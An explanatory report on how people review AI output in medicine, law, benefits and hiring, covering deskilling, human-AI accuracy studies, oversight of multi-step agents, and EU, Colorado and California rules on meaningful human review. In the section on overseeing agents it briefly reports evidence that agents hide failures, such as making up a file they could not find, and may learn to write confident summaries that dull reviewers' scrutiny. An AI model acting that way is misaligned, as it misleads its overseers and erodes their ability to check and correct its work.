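Some skills may fade more than others. In a 2014 study by Stephen Casner and colleagues, 16 airline pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator with different amounts of automation. Their ability to control the aircraft and scan the instruments was mostly intact, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble with the mental tasks that automation normally handles, such as tracking their position without a map display or recognising a failed instrument. Reviewing an AI's work consists almost entirely of this kind of thinking, so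 people who review its drafts may lose more of the skill they need than the pilots' aircraft handling suggests.

In 2013 the US Federal Aviation Administration encouraged airlines to have pilots fly manually when conditions were suitable. It also requires airlines to train pilots in specific manual tasks, including instrument departures and arrivals and flight without reliable airspeed readings. Pilots can practise these in a simulator, where mistakes are harmless and an instructor can see them. A hospital or law firm could copy this approach by naming the tasks that staff must still be able to do without AI and having them practise on old cases with known answers. Aviation's experience makes the idea credible, but it does not show how much practice a radiologist or a benefits caseworker would need.

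### What preserves skill

Some designs have protected learning in experiments. In Bastani's trial, a tutor that guided students instead of giving them answers avoided most of the harm. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) tested feedback that prompted people to think about when they were handing work to the AI, and their later unaided scores were close to those of people who had never had the AI. In an exercise-recommendation task by Buçinca and colleagues, described in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification*, people did better on their own afterwards if the AI had given contrastive explanations, which compare one option with another, than if it had explained only its own choice. These experiments tested learners soon after they had used the AI, and none followed working professionals for months.

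For professionals, the most common proposal is to schedule work with the AI switched off. In a letter with the same title as the Polish study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) recommend doing this in routine practice or in simulation, and auditing performance separately with and without AI. They expect clinicians to practise less of what a reliable tool does for them and to turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only if the institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is missing or misleading. In another letter, Levartovsky and Kopylov recommend sessions without AI for trainees, and Siddique suggests something similar for experts.

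Nobody has tested whether regular practice without AI preserves the skill, and the colonoscopy studies have mixed results. The Polish endoscopists were already doing 47% of their examinations without AI in the months when their unaided detection fell. If AI caused the fall, working without it nearly half the time did not prevent the decline. The Japanese endoscopists also worked both with and without AI, and their detection did not fall. Practice may need feedback to be useful, and an endoscopist who misses an adenoma on an AI-free day usually never finds out.

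The European curriculum recommends monitoring detection rates before, during and after the introduction of AI. A hospital can't go back and collect the first measurement once AI is in use. The recommendation rests on expert opinion because Mori and colleagues found no prospective studies to support a stronger standard.

Practice without AI also uses up some of the time the AI saves. If an AI cuts the time per case by 40% and staff do one case in ten without it, the overall saving drops to 36%. That is a modest loss if the practice preserves the skill. Patients may also be worse off where the AI improves results. If endoscopists like Norway's less experienced group switched the software off for practice, they could leave polyps behind. Practising on recorded cases would avoid that risk, although watching a recording doesn't train a doctor to steer the camera.

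## When does a human reviewer improve on the AI alone?

Even a reviewer whose skills haven't declined can make an AI's work worse. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafted replies, review cut the number of wrong ones from 50 to 40. Suppose a better model makes only 20 errors, and the reviewer still corrects 40% of the bad drafts and spoils about 1% of the good ones. The reviewer now corrects 8 drafts and spoils about 10, so patients receive about 22 wrong replies, two more than they would without review.

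If the AI is wrong in a share q of cases, and the reviewer corrects a share s of those errors but spoils a share f of the correct outputs, review reduces errors only when

s × q > f × (1 − q)

If the AI errs in 5% of cases, a reviewer who corrects 40% of its errors can wrongly change up to about 2.1% of its correct outputs without doing worse than the AI alone. If the AI errs in only 1% of cases, that limit falls to about 0.4%. As the AI improves, it therefore takes fewer harmful overrides to cancel out the benefit of review.

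In medicine, a physician's supervision may sometimes make AI less accurate, partly because people resist algorithmic advice, according to epocrates' summary of an August 2026 *JAMA* essay by Ezekiel Emanuel of the University of Pennsylvania and his co-authors. Such resistance appeared in 75% of studies on the subject and was strongest among experts. Emanuel and his co-authors expect AI alone to do better than doctors who use it, and project that it will be ready for some medical tasks by 2030 (Chief Healthcare Executive, 2026). However, the evidence that AI outperforms physicians includes simulated exams, as Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) notes, so the size of its lead in ordinary clinics is uncertain.

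In some routine work, AI already performs as well as human experts. Buzby (2026), in *AI-interpreted echocardiograms comparable to human reports, may halve reading time*, reports a trial in which AI interpretations of heart ultrasounds met the standard for being no worse than human ones. The cardiologists who checked the drafts could not tell which ones came from the AI. When drafts are that good, a cardiologist has few errors to correct and many opportunities to introduce new ones by changing correct findings.

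### Better than the person, or better than both?

A person working with an AI can do better than the person alone but still worse than the AI alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, found this pattern in a meta-analysis of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone (95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (0.07 to 0.39).

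The table shows the share of correct answers in four experiments. The first two appear in the meta-analysis, and the other two are the debt-claim and knee-scan experiments described earlier.

| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Spotting fake hotel reviews** | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| **Identifying birds in photographs** | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| **Checking debt claims** | 88% | About 93% | About 94% |
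| **Finding ligament ruptures in knee scans** | 87% | About 91% | 96% |

For hotel reviews, people using the AI were 14 points more accurate than people working alone, but 4 points less accurate than the AI alone. A company that only compared its staff with and without the tool would see the improvement but miss that the AI was more accurate by itself.

Vaccaro and colleagues found that when people were better than the AI at a task, people working with the AI usually outperformed both people alone and the AI alone, by 0.46 standard deviations on average. When the AI was better, people working with it did worse than the AI alone, by 0.54 standard deviations on average. They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems studied.

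The knee scans are an exception, because the AI was more accurate than the clinicians and the combination beat both. The clinicians corrected about two thirds of the AI's errors and overturned fewer than 1% of its correct diagnoses. They could improve on the AI because most of them could correctly diagnose the scans it got wrong. For debt claims, the one-point gain over the AI alone could be due to chance.

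The kind of work also seems to matter. Human-AI combinations did 0.27 standard deviations worse than the better of the two alone in tasks where people chose between fixed options, and 0.19 better in tasks where people created something, such as text. The second estimate rests on few results and could be due to chance. Drafting a letter may therefore suit joint work better than approving a claim, although a well-written letter can still contain a dangerous error. Most of these experiments also predate current AI models.

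Clinical studies show a similar split between the two comparisons. Peng Liu and colleagues reviewed 52 of them in 2025. According to their abstract, which Fitton (2025) reposted on a health forum, AI can improve clinicians' performance, but the pair rarely reaches its full potential. Junior clinicians gained more than senior ones.

Some clinicians gain nothing because they keep their own answer. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* describes a cardiologist whose low accuracy did not improve with AI, which the researchers interpret as resistance to changing an established practice. The other four cardiologists became faster, and their average score on a standard measure of accuracy rose from 0.866 to 0.894. The researchers excluded the fifth from these figures after seeing the results, so the figures overstate the benefit for a whole department.

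The comparison an employer needs depends on what it is allowed to do. If the law requires a person to decide, the employer needs to compare that person's work with and without AI, and equal accuracy in less time is already a gain. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* cites a randomised study by Guido and colleagues in which people working with AI to find patients for cancer trials were as accurate as people reading charts by hand, and needed much less time. Testing the AI alone is still useful because it shows whether the reviewers are removing errors or adding them.

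### Can reviewers learn when to overrule the AI?

Most experiments gave people little chance to learn where the AI was weak. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2026) re-examined the 74 papers behind the meta-analysis. A typical experiment had one session, 30 cases and no practice, and never told participants which answers were right. Only 10 of the papers included conditions that gave participants this feedback.

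Feedback seemed to matter most when the AI also explained its answers. With explanations but no feedback, human-AI combinations did 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the human or the AI alone (95% credible interval 0.11 to 0.48). With both explanations and feedback, they did 0.30 better, but the interval ran from 0.18 worse to 0.48 better. People may believe an explanation until they can compare it with the right answer.

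None of the experiments varied feedback at random, so other differences between them could explain the pattern. Berger and colleagues also warn that feedback helps less when it is late or unreliable, as is common in regulated work. A radiologist, for example, may wait two years to learn about a missed cancer. Even immediate results are not always enough, since the physicians Vinas and colleagues studied saw each patient's outcome and still overrated the drug. Reviewers would get quicker feedback by practicing on old cases, ideally including some with the AI's typical mistakes.

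### What reviewers do besides raising accuracy

Even where an AI is more accurate than any available reviewer, an organisation may want a person involved for other reasons.

**Accountability.** An AI cannot bear responsibility, as *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making* notes, so a person has to answer to the patient or claimant. That person must know the case well enough to explain the decision, and must have been free to decide otherwise. A reviewer who signs after reading for a few seconds gives the patient little beyond someone to blame. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare* found that studies often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

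A human reviewer can be useful on appeal even if they are less accurate than the AI on average, because claimants may bring facts that were not in the file. Someone refused a benefit needs an official who can reopen the case and reverse the result. This official should not have made the original decision, and needs the original evidence and whatever the claimant adds. But appeals protect only people who make them, and most people sued over a debt in Los Angeles never respond to the lawsuit.

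To improve on the AI in unusual cases, a reviewer needs information or experience that the AI lacks. The Danish radiologists who found cancers in scans rated low-risk had the women's earlier images, which the AI did not have.

Faulty software can repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, so it can harm more people than a careless caseworker with a single caseload. Somebody has to notice the pattern and be able to stop the system. Noticing it requires seeing many cases over time, which a reviewer working through them one by one may not be able to do.

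### How strong is the evidence for each arrangement?

Employers can change how people review an AI's work, as well as who reviews it. In the table, strong evidence means a large randomised trial in routine work that tracked missed errors. Moderate means a randomised experiment with realistic cases, and weak means evidence that is indirect, conflicting or from very few people.

| Arrangement | Evidence | Main reason for the grade |
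|---|---|---|
| **Dividing cases between AI and person** | Strong in breast screening, weak elsewhere | One trial of about 106,000 women, but few experiments in other work |
| **Linking outputs to their sources** | Moderate | One trial with 66 law students measured both time and accuracy |
| **Judging before seeing the AI's answer** | Weak | Studies disagree |
| **A second independent reader** | Weak | Double reading finds more cancers, but few studies test it on AI errors |
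| **Protected time and authority** | Weak | No trial has varied either one |
| **Better review screens** | Weak | Eight tutors described their work, and nobody counted errors |
| **Limits and approval points for AI agents** | Untested | The case rests on argument and research on other systems |

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Asking reviewers to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should stop them from anchoring on it. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, using an AI that they made steadily less reliable. They call their 48 participants physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students.

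Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation. They then edited its recommendations so that accuracy fell across four blocks of ten recordings, from 90% to 60%, 50% and 0%. In the last block they also paired each sound with the picture of a different recording, as a further sign that something was wrong. Half the participants saw the AI's recommendation before hearing the sound. The others gave their own answer first and could then change it.

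In the first block, the AI was right on 90% of recordings and participants were right on 81%, so on average they must have rejected at least one in ten of its correct recommendations. In later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than people working without it.

By the last block, average accuracy had fallen to 58%. The AI was always wrong, and guessing between the two possible answers would have scored 50%. Participants who judged first scored 52%, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. Each group had 24 people and scores varied widely, so this is only weak evidence that judging first lowered accuracy, but there is no sign that it helped.

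Few participants realised that the AI was failing. When answering an open question afterwards, six of the 48 mentioned that it had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly whether the system had changed, 18 said they had noticed a decline. Average trust in the AI fell only from 3.40 to 3.03 on a five-point scale, even though its last ten recommendations were all wrong.

The participants who judged first often gave up their own answer after seeing the AI's recommendation. Their initial answers did not become less accurate, but their confidence fell, and it fell earlier than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised 96% led people to doubt themselves instead of the AI.

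Deferring made sense given what they had been told. Suppose a physician is right 80% of the time, the AI is right 96% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. When they disagree, the AI is right in about 86% of cases. If the AI's accuracy falls to 50%, the physician is right in 80% of disagreements. A physician who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer can tell when they disagree, but needs an up-to-date estimate of the AI's accuracy to decide which answer is more likely to be right. Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers are better placed than individual physicians to detect such a decline, because they can monitor results across many patients.

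The experiment exaggerated the failure and compressed it into a short session. Participants could not examine a patient, and the blocks always came in the same order. A subtler fault would probably be harder to notice, but examining the patient might help. The paper does not report how long each group took.

### When judging first might still help

Other studies support judging first, but they measure deference to the AI instead. In Columbia DBMI's account, clinicians deferred less when they judged the case before seeing the AI's output. Less deference raises accuracy when the AI is wrong but lowers it when the AI is right. That may be why Peng Liu's review found larger gains when clinicians looked at the case and the AI's output together than when they judged first.

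Radiologists also judged first under Germany's breast-screening safety net, but the AI then caught what they had missed. The heart-sound experiment tested whether people would catch the AI's mistakes, which is harder for someone who believes the AI is almost always right.

Judging first also takes time, and if the reviewer has to do the whole task before seeing the AI's version, most of the productivity gain disappears. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first may preserve diagnostic skill, which could justify using it for a sample of cases.

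### Dividing the cases

An AI and a person can also be more accurate together than either is alone if they divide the cases, with neither overruling the other. Suppose an AI is right on 99% of routine cases and 85% of difficult ones, while a person is right on 95% of both. If half the cases are routine, the AI alone is right on 92% of all cases and the person alone on 95%. If the AI takes the routine cases and the person takes the difficult ones, together they are right on 97%, and the person handles half as many cases as they would alone.

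Dividing cases between the AI and human reviewers works only if someone can tell which cases are routine before knowing the answers. The MASAI trial divided scans by the AI's score and stayed within its limit on interval cancers, but a person still read every scan, so the trial does not show what the AI would have missed on its own.

Only three of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues analysed assigned separate parts of a task to the person and the AI in advance. On average, the combination did slightly better than the stronger of the two alone, with a wide margin of error. Dividing tasks this way is promising mainly because it avoids asking a weaker judge to correct a stronger one, but the AI's mistakes on routine cases go unseen unless someone checks a sample.

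### Sources and second readers

Evidence is stronger for giving reviewers links to source documents than for giving them the AI's explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant benefit from showing people the AI's explanation or its confidence, whereas law students reviewing debt claims were faster and more accurate with linked quotations. Reviewers can use a link to check a claim, but an explanation may only make the claim sound convincing. Links do not help if people do not open them, and the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) cites research in which people treated the mere presence of citations as a sign of accuracy.

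A second reader catches more errors than one reader given twice the time only if the second reader knows different things, looks in different places or is less tired. If two people each catch 40% of errors and their misses are unrelated, together they catch 64%. In Lijo's model of checking, one person who spends twice as long also catches 64%.

Showing the second reader the AI's answer and the first reader's approval could remove that advantage. Berger and colleagues note that statistically combining human and AI judgments works well when the judgments are independent. An organisation could therefore have the second reader work from the source documents and look more closely wherever the two readers disagree. This takes another person's time, so it suits decisions where a missed error would have serious consequences. The breast-screening results suggest that low-risk cases may not need a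 second reader.

### Time and authority to disagree

Reviewers cannot use their judgment if they lack the time to form it or are afraid of the consequences of acting on it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend enforced breaks, shared shifts for long tasks, and an end to targets that reward volume over scrutiny. They also want approvals to come from someone who does not benefit from them. These proposals follow from older research on fatigue and incentives, but no study described here randomly assigned reviewers more time or stronger protection and then counted the errors they missed.

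*Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that these doctors could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. Even if a hospital promises not to discipline doctors for overriding the AI, it cannot promise how a court will see the decision. If doctors recorded their reasons for accepting the AI's advice as well as for rejecting it, disagreement would at least not be the only choice they had to defend.

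### Three months of overseeing a learning assistant

Eight tutors on a university statistics course had time and freedom when overseeing an AI assistant, but these were not enough to make the work feel worthwhile. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed the tutors for three months as they reviewed the assistant's conversations with 159 students. Each tutor read at least five conversations a week and wrote comments on how the assistant should have behaved.

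The tutors generally found the workload manageable and felt free to choose how they worked. But they found the task repetitive, did not know whether their comments changed anything, and felt cut off from the students. One tutor called the task "time-consuming for the wrong reasons".

In week nine, the researchers added five features to the software and changed the assistant's instructions to reflect the tutors' comments. The tutors most liked a filter for choosing conversations and a page for sharing interesting ones with each other. They also liked getting comments on their own feedback, but wanted them more often. Doubts about their impact remained because the assistant had changed only once.

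The tutors also had no agreed standard for a good answer. One realised that he had criticised the assistant for opposite things in two conversations. Faas and colleagues conclude that no screen design can fix this, because someone has to decide what the assistant should do.

The study measured how the work felt to the tutors and did not count missed errors or time saved. The tutors had only about three weeks with the new features, and mistakes in a statistics course are less serious than mistakes in medicine. The study does suggest that regulated work could easily be improved by telling reviewers what happened to the problems they reported.

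### When there is no single output to approve

AI agents use other software to carry out tasks over many steps. An agent handling an insurance claim might read the file, request a missing invoice, calculate the payment, update the customer's record and send the money. A claims handler who approves this plan has not approved the figures the agent will use. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) makes the general point that a person who sees only a high-level plan cannot catch an error in its details.

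Small error rates add up over many steps. If each step is right 99% of the time and errors are independent, a 30-step task has a 26% chance of containing at least one error. A wrong policy limit at the third step can make every later calculation wrong, even if each follows correctly from the one before.

Asking for approval at every step is not a good solution. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve after repeatedly clicking to let an agent continue. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) warns that frequent or rushed requests lower the quality of review and use up the time the agent was meant to save. Reading everything afterwards is also difficult, because an agent can produce more text than a person can follow.

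Reviewers then look for shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers assumed an agent would follow its plan. They also cite evidence that agents sometimes hide failures, for example by making up a file they could not find. A claims handler should therefore check the log of what the agent did, since the agent's summary may be wrong.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends deciding which actions need approval based on how risky they are and whether they can be reversed. The insurance agent might then need approval to send money or refuse a claim, but not to request invoices. A person could review each day's record updates together, which would make patterns easier to see while mistakes can still be fixed.

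Employers can also set limits before the agent starts, such as a maximum payment or a list of records it may not change. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) examines this approach for systems that act too fast or too independently for anyone to supervise in real time. Setting limits in advance gives people time to think but requires them to foresee what could go wrong. For example, a limit of $1,000 per payment would stop a transfer of $1 million, but not a thousand wrong payments of $900. Faas and colleagues note that nobody has yet studied this form of oversight empirically.

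Mitchell and colleagues go further and argue that overseeing agents weakens the abilities people need to do it. There is good evidence that people find it hard to stay alert when little goes wrong. Lasting damage is less certain, because the evidence for it includes workers' own accounts and an early study of brain activity during essay writing, and the colonoscopy studies have conflicting results on deskilling.

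They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns results for the user to judge, they say, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan already under way. This difference is real, but it does not rule out learning. Berger's reanalysis suggests that people may get better at working with AI when they find out which answers were right, and an employer could give agent supervisors that information. Research so far offers little help in deciding whether people will adapt because, as *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) points out, most of it either tests artificial checking tasks or is conceptual.

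The Singapore document would let employers relax approval requirements as an agent proves reliable. That is sensible if someone has independently checked the agent's work. A record of 10,000 approvals with no objections could mean that the agent made no mistakes, or that reviewers had stopped reading. Mitchell and colleagues add that agents trained on such approvals may learn to write confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less informative.

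## What do regulators accept as real human review?

Regulators differ in how much evidence of human review they require beyond a recorded approval, which shows only that someone clicked a button. A rule can require an organisation to show that a person was present when it made a decision, that the person could intervene, or that the person reviewed the case independently.

Suppose an AI recommends refusing a loan and a loan officer signs the refusal. Her signature proves that she was present, but on its own it is only formal oversight. Her training, her access to the applicant's documents and her authority to grant the loan show that she could have intervened. To prove that she reviewed the application herself, the bank needs further evidence, such as her notes on the payslips.

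### The EU asks for people who can intervene

Most of the duties in the EU AI Act apply to systems it classes as high-risk. These include AI that assesses creditworthiness, prices life or health insurance, screens job applicants or evaluates claims for public benefits. The Act divides the duties between the provider, which develops the system, and the deployer, which uses it. If a bank buys a credit-scoring model, the vendor is the provider and the bank is the deployer, but a bank that builds a model for its own lending is both.

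Article 14 is about design, so it falls mainly on the provider. The vendor must build the system so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. It can put safeguards into the software or specify measures for the bank to carry out. Either way, the people who oversee the system must be able to:

- understand what it can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
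- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system.

Article 26 requires the bank, as the deployer, to follow the vendor's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The bank must also monitor the system, report serious incidents and keep the system's logs for at least six months.

These articles mostly require that reviewers be able to overrule the system. A bank, for example, has to show that its loan officers could have rejected the score, but not that an officer examined any particular application. The Act does require actual checking for remote biometric identification, such as matching a face on camera to a database. Two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although the law can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum.

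The AI Act deserves some credit for being one of the few laws that name automation bias. But awareness of the bias is weak protection, since the AI in the knee-scan experiment misled clinicians even after they were warned about its mistakes.

A system in these fields can also be exempt from the high-risk category if it only prepares material for a person's assessment and does not profile people. This exemption makes sense if the person checks the original documents. But if an officer reads only the AI's summary, a missing fact can lead to a wrong refusal as easily as a bad score can.

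None of these duties applies yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for uses such as lending and hiring, and to August 2, 2028 for AI that is part of products covered by EU safety law.

Article 14 doesn't explain how a provider proves that people can oversee its system effectively. Technical standards are meant to explain this, and the law will presume that a provider who follows an officially recognised standard meets the matching requirement. CEN and CENELEC, the European bodies writing the standards, missed their original 2025 deadline, and the European Commission gave the delay as a reason for postponing the duties. Until a recognised standard covers oversight, each provider has to show for itself that its design allows effective oversight.

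### Colorado presumes that a score someone saw made a difference

Colorado's law requires more evidence of what the reviewer did. The state enacted it in May 2026 to replace a 2024 AI law that never took effect, and the new law applies from January 1, 2027.

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or public benefits. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a minimal factor in it and affects the outcome, for example by ranking applicants or narrowing the options. Incidental and clerical uses don't count.

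The Act also leaves out much of the work in which people check AI output. It excludes fraud prevention, money-laundering controls, and tools that an individual uses solely to summarise, organise, translate or draft information for human review of administrative processing. It therefore probably doesn't cover an AI scribe that drafts a doctor's notes or software that helps a bank analyst close money-laundering alerts.

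Human review matters at two points under the Act. The first is when an organisation makes a decision. If a person's independent judgment shows that the AI did not materially influence the decision, the Act does not cover the tool. The second is after a refusal, when the person affected can ask for a new review.

The attorney general adopted rules on November 19, 2026 that set out how an organisation can prove independent judgment. They start with a presumption. As Staney quotes the adopted text, an output is "presumed to Materially Influence" a decision if it ranks, scores, classifies or recommends, and the deployer reviewed it before or during the decision-making process. The deployer can rebut the presumption with evidence that:

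- the decision-maker examined substantial information for themselves, beyond what the AI produced
- they had enough time for this
- they were free to look into the case on their own authority
- they had expertise in the subject
- the deployer made a decision that went against the output.

Most of the criteria in this list match conditions that Gaube and colleagues set for effective oversight. A court attorney with four minutes per debt case, or a loan officer whose manager discourages overrides, would have trouble meeting these criteria. A quota of 200 files a day would be evidence that an employer's process does not include real human review.

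Decisions against the AI's output are less useful evidence of real review, because reviewers rarely have good reason to disagree with an accurate AI. Suppose a landlord makes 30 rental decisions a year with an AI that is wrong 1% of the time, and the reviewer catches half of its errors. A justified override would happen about once every seven years. Overriding some correct recommendations would produce overrides sooner, but it would harm the applicants and prove nothing about the quality of the review.

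Experiments give the presumption good support. The clinicians in the knee-scan study didn't realise that the AI had misled them, so a manager's sincere statement that she ignored a score is weak evidence that she did. But the skin-lesion pilot shows a weakness in the rebuttal, because wrong advice changed the answers of doctors who had already assessed the case. A deployer might therefore prove that its staff reviewed the evidence independently even when the score changed the decision.

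### The hiring manager and the match score

Staney describes a hiring example from the rules. Before choosing whom to hire, a manager studies samples of the candidates' work, interviews them all and sees the score the AI gave each one. The state still presumes that the score materially influenced her decision, because she saw it while deciding. She can probably rebut the presumption with evidence of her own review, but she can't if she hires the top name on a ranked list without looking at anything else.

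The two managers might hire the same person, and both could truthfully say that a human made the final decision. The difference is the first manager's use of work samples and interviews, and whether that manager can document it.

Many employers use AI earlier, to decide whom to interview. The August draft of the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* describes an employer whose tool picks 10 of 87 applicants for interview. The draft treats the other 77 as having received an adverse outcome. The manager may have careful notes, but only on the ten she met. To rebut the presumption for the other 77, the employer would need someone to have read their applications, so the tool would no longer save it that work.

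An employer could also ask managers to record their own assessment before opening the score. That would produce a dated record of independent judgment but might not improve decisions. In the heart-sound experiment, judging first showed no sign of helping participants resist a failing AI.

If an employer fails to rebut the presumption, the Act covers the tool, so rejected candidates are entitled to notices and can ask for a review. This does not mean that the employer has broken the law or discriminated against anyone. Some employers may find it cheaper to treat every score as covered than to document each manager's reasoning. Employers in Colorado could then send many more notices without any change in how carefully managers read applications.

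### A second look after a refusal

Under the adopted rules, a covered employer has 30 days to tell a rejected candidate what role the AI played. If the candidate asks for more information, the employer has 15 days to answer. It must confirm a request for human review within 10 days and complete the review within 45.

A candidate rejected on March 1 might therefore hear about the AI on March 31. If she asks for a review that day, the employer must confirm by April 10 and can take until May 15 to finish, by which time it may have filled the job.

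Under the Act, meaningful human review requires a trained reviewer with authority to approve, modify or override the decision. The reviewer must consider the relevant primary evidence available and must not default to the AI's output. They also need enough information to understand that output, including the tool's limitations, the kinds of data it uses and the main factors behind the result.

The August draft adds to this definition, although the Colorado Department of Law revised the draft before adopting the final text. Where feasible, the reviewer should be someone who did not make the original decision and does not work under the person who did. Senior managers must not steer the reviewer, and the deployer must protect the reviewer from retaliation. The deployer must also record who reviewed the case, when, what evidence they used, and why they confirmed or changed the result.

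In one of the draft's examples, a property company uses AI to decide which leases to renew and refuses to renew a tenant's lease partly because of recorded rule violations. An investigation had cleared her of some of these violations, but the AI did not have that information. Running the AI again would produce the same refusal, so the reviewer has to consider the tenant's evidence.

In another example, the draft requires much less of the reviewer. A store refuses a customer a credit card. The reviewer confirms the refusal after finding that the AI worked as intended and that the customer's credit score was below the threshold. The reviewer doesn't have to examine the underlying evidence, which is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition requiring the reviewer to consider primary evidence. If the credit score was wrong, the reviewer would miss the error unless the customer separately asked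 to correct the data.

Under the adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the review. That stops a reviewer from asking the same system again, but it could also rule out help that improves accuracy. Law students judging debt claims did better with a tool that linked them to the right page. The August draft bars only "ADMT", the Act's term for automated decision-making technology. The term excludes tools that only organise or present information for certain kinds of human review. That wording might still allow a search tool, but probably not the Default Assistant's "Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied" recommendation.

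These reviews also reduce the time an employer saves. Suppose an AI saves 10 minutes on each application and a review without AI takes two hours. If one applicant in 12 asks for a review, the reviews take as much time as the AI saved. Most applicants probably won't ask, but an employer that counts only the minutes saved on first decisions will overstate its productivity.

The right to a review applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Under the August draft, the harm to the person is weighed against the cost of the review, the deployer's size and the availability of qualified reviewers, and the deployer bears the burden of proof. The draft presumes that a review is reasonable where a refusal severely and irreversibly denies someone a basic need such as housing.

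### Not yet final and not yet enforced

As of December 3, 2026, the attorney general had adopted the rules, but they were not yet final, according to Staney. Only the attorney general can enforce the Act. Companies have 60 days to fix a violation, and the Act gives individuals no new right to sue.

A federal court order also blocks enforcement for now. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 law, and in April 2026 it joined the US Justice Department and Colorado's attorney general in asking the court to suspend the case's deadlines. The law firm Proskauer reports that the order, dated April 27, bars enforcement until 14 days after the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. xAI is to file that request within 28 days of the final adoption of rules, including rules under a replacement law.

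Violations up to the end of that 14-day period are also safe from penalties and investigation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026). The duties still begin on January 1, 2027, but an employer that ignores a candidate's request that month may therefore never be penalized for it, even if Colorado wins the case.

### What business and consumer groups wanted

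Business groups objected to the timing and to the breadth of the presumption. Crenshaw (2026), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, asked for at least twelve months to comply after the final rules are published. The attorney general had promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw replied that such a promise does not bind later enforcement decisions and gives companies nothing definite to plan around.

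The securities industry group SIFMA (2026) wanted enforcement to start in January 2028. It also argued that parts of the August draft went beyond the Act, including a duty to pause a refusal during the review where possible. But it supported the response deadlines. The American Financial Services Association's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026) pointed out that the deadlines match those in California's privacy law.

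The complaint about timing is reasonable, because companies had only six weeks between the adoption of the rules and the start of the Act to appoint and train independent reviewers. The court order and the 60-day cure period reduce the risk of punishment but don't give applicants the reviews they are entitled to.

The technology trade group CCIA (2026) complained about breadth, saying that Colorado's threshold is much lower than California's. In its *Comment on Colorado ADMT*, written about the August draft, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked for objective signs that a person was meaningfully involved, such as authority to review relevant information and to approve, modify or reject a recommendation.

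The experiments give little reason to trust a test based only on whether reviewers can change the AI's output. The physicians in Biro's study had full authority to rewrite the AI's replies to patients but still missed most of the serious errors. Under the adopted rules, regulators count authority as evidence of real review but also look for an independent review of other information.

Consumer groups wanted stronger rules. EPIC, a privacy group, submitted comments with the Consumer Federation of America and Fairplay, and one of its lawyers testified at the October hearing. The most important weakness for the people these decisions affect may be in the Act itself, which lets a company refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable. Applicants with the least money at stake will probably have the weakest claim to a review, even when being wrongly rejected matters a great deal to them.

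### California exempts tools with a real reviewer

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on January 1, 2027. They apply only when a system replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that a system does this when its output is used to make a significant decision without human involvement. To count as involved, a person must know how to interpret and use the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have authority to make or change the decision.

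On paper, California's test is demanding, because the reviewer must do the analysis as well as be able to do it. Unlike passing Colorado's test for review after a refusal, passing California's takes the system outside the rules altogether, so applicants lose the notices and choices they would otherwise get. California also does not presume that a score influenced the decision just because someone saw it.

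The table applies these rules to three ways of hiring. The EU column describes the duties due in December 2027.

| What the employer does | Colorado | California | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Manager studies work samples, interviews everyone and sees the AI score** | Covered unless the employer proves the independent review | Not covered if the manager meets the three-part test | Employer must assign a capable overseer |
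| **Manager hires the top-ranked candidate without looking further** | Covered | Covered, because nobody analysed other relevant information | Same duty |
| **AI picks 10 of 87 for interview and nobody reads the other applications** | Covered | Covered for the 77 rejected | Same duty |

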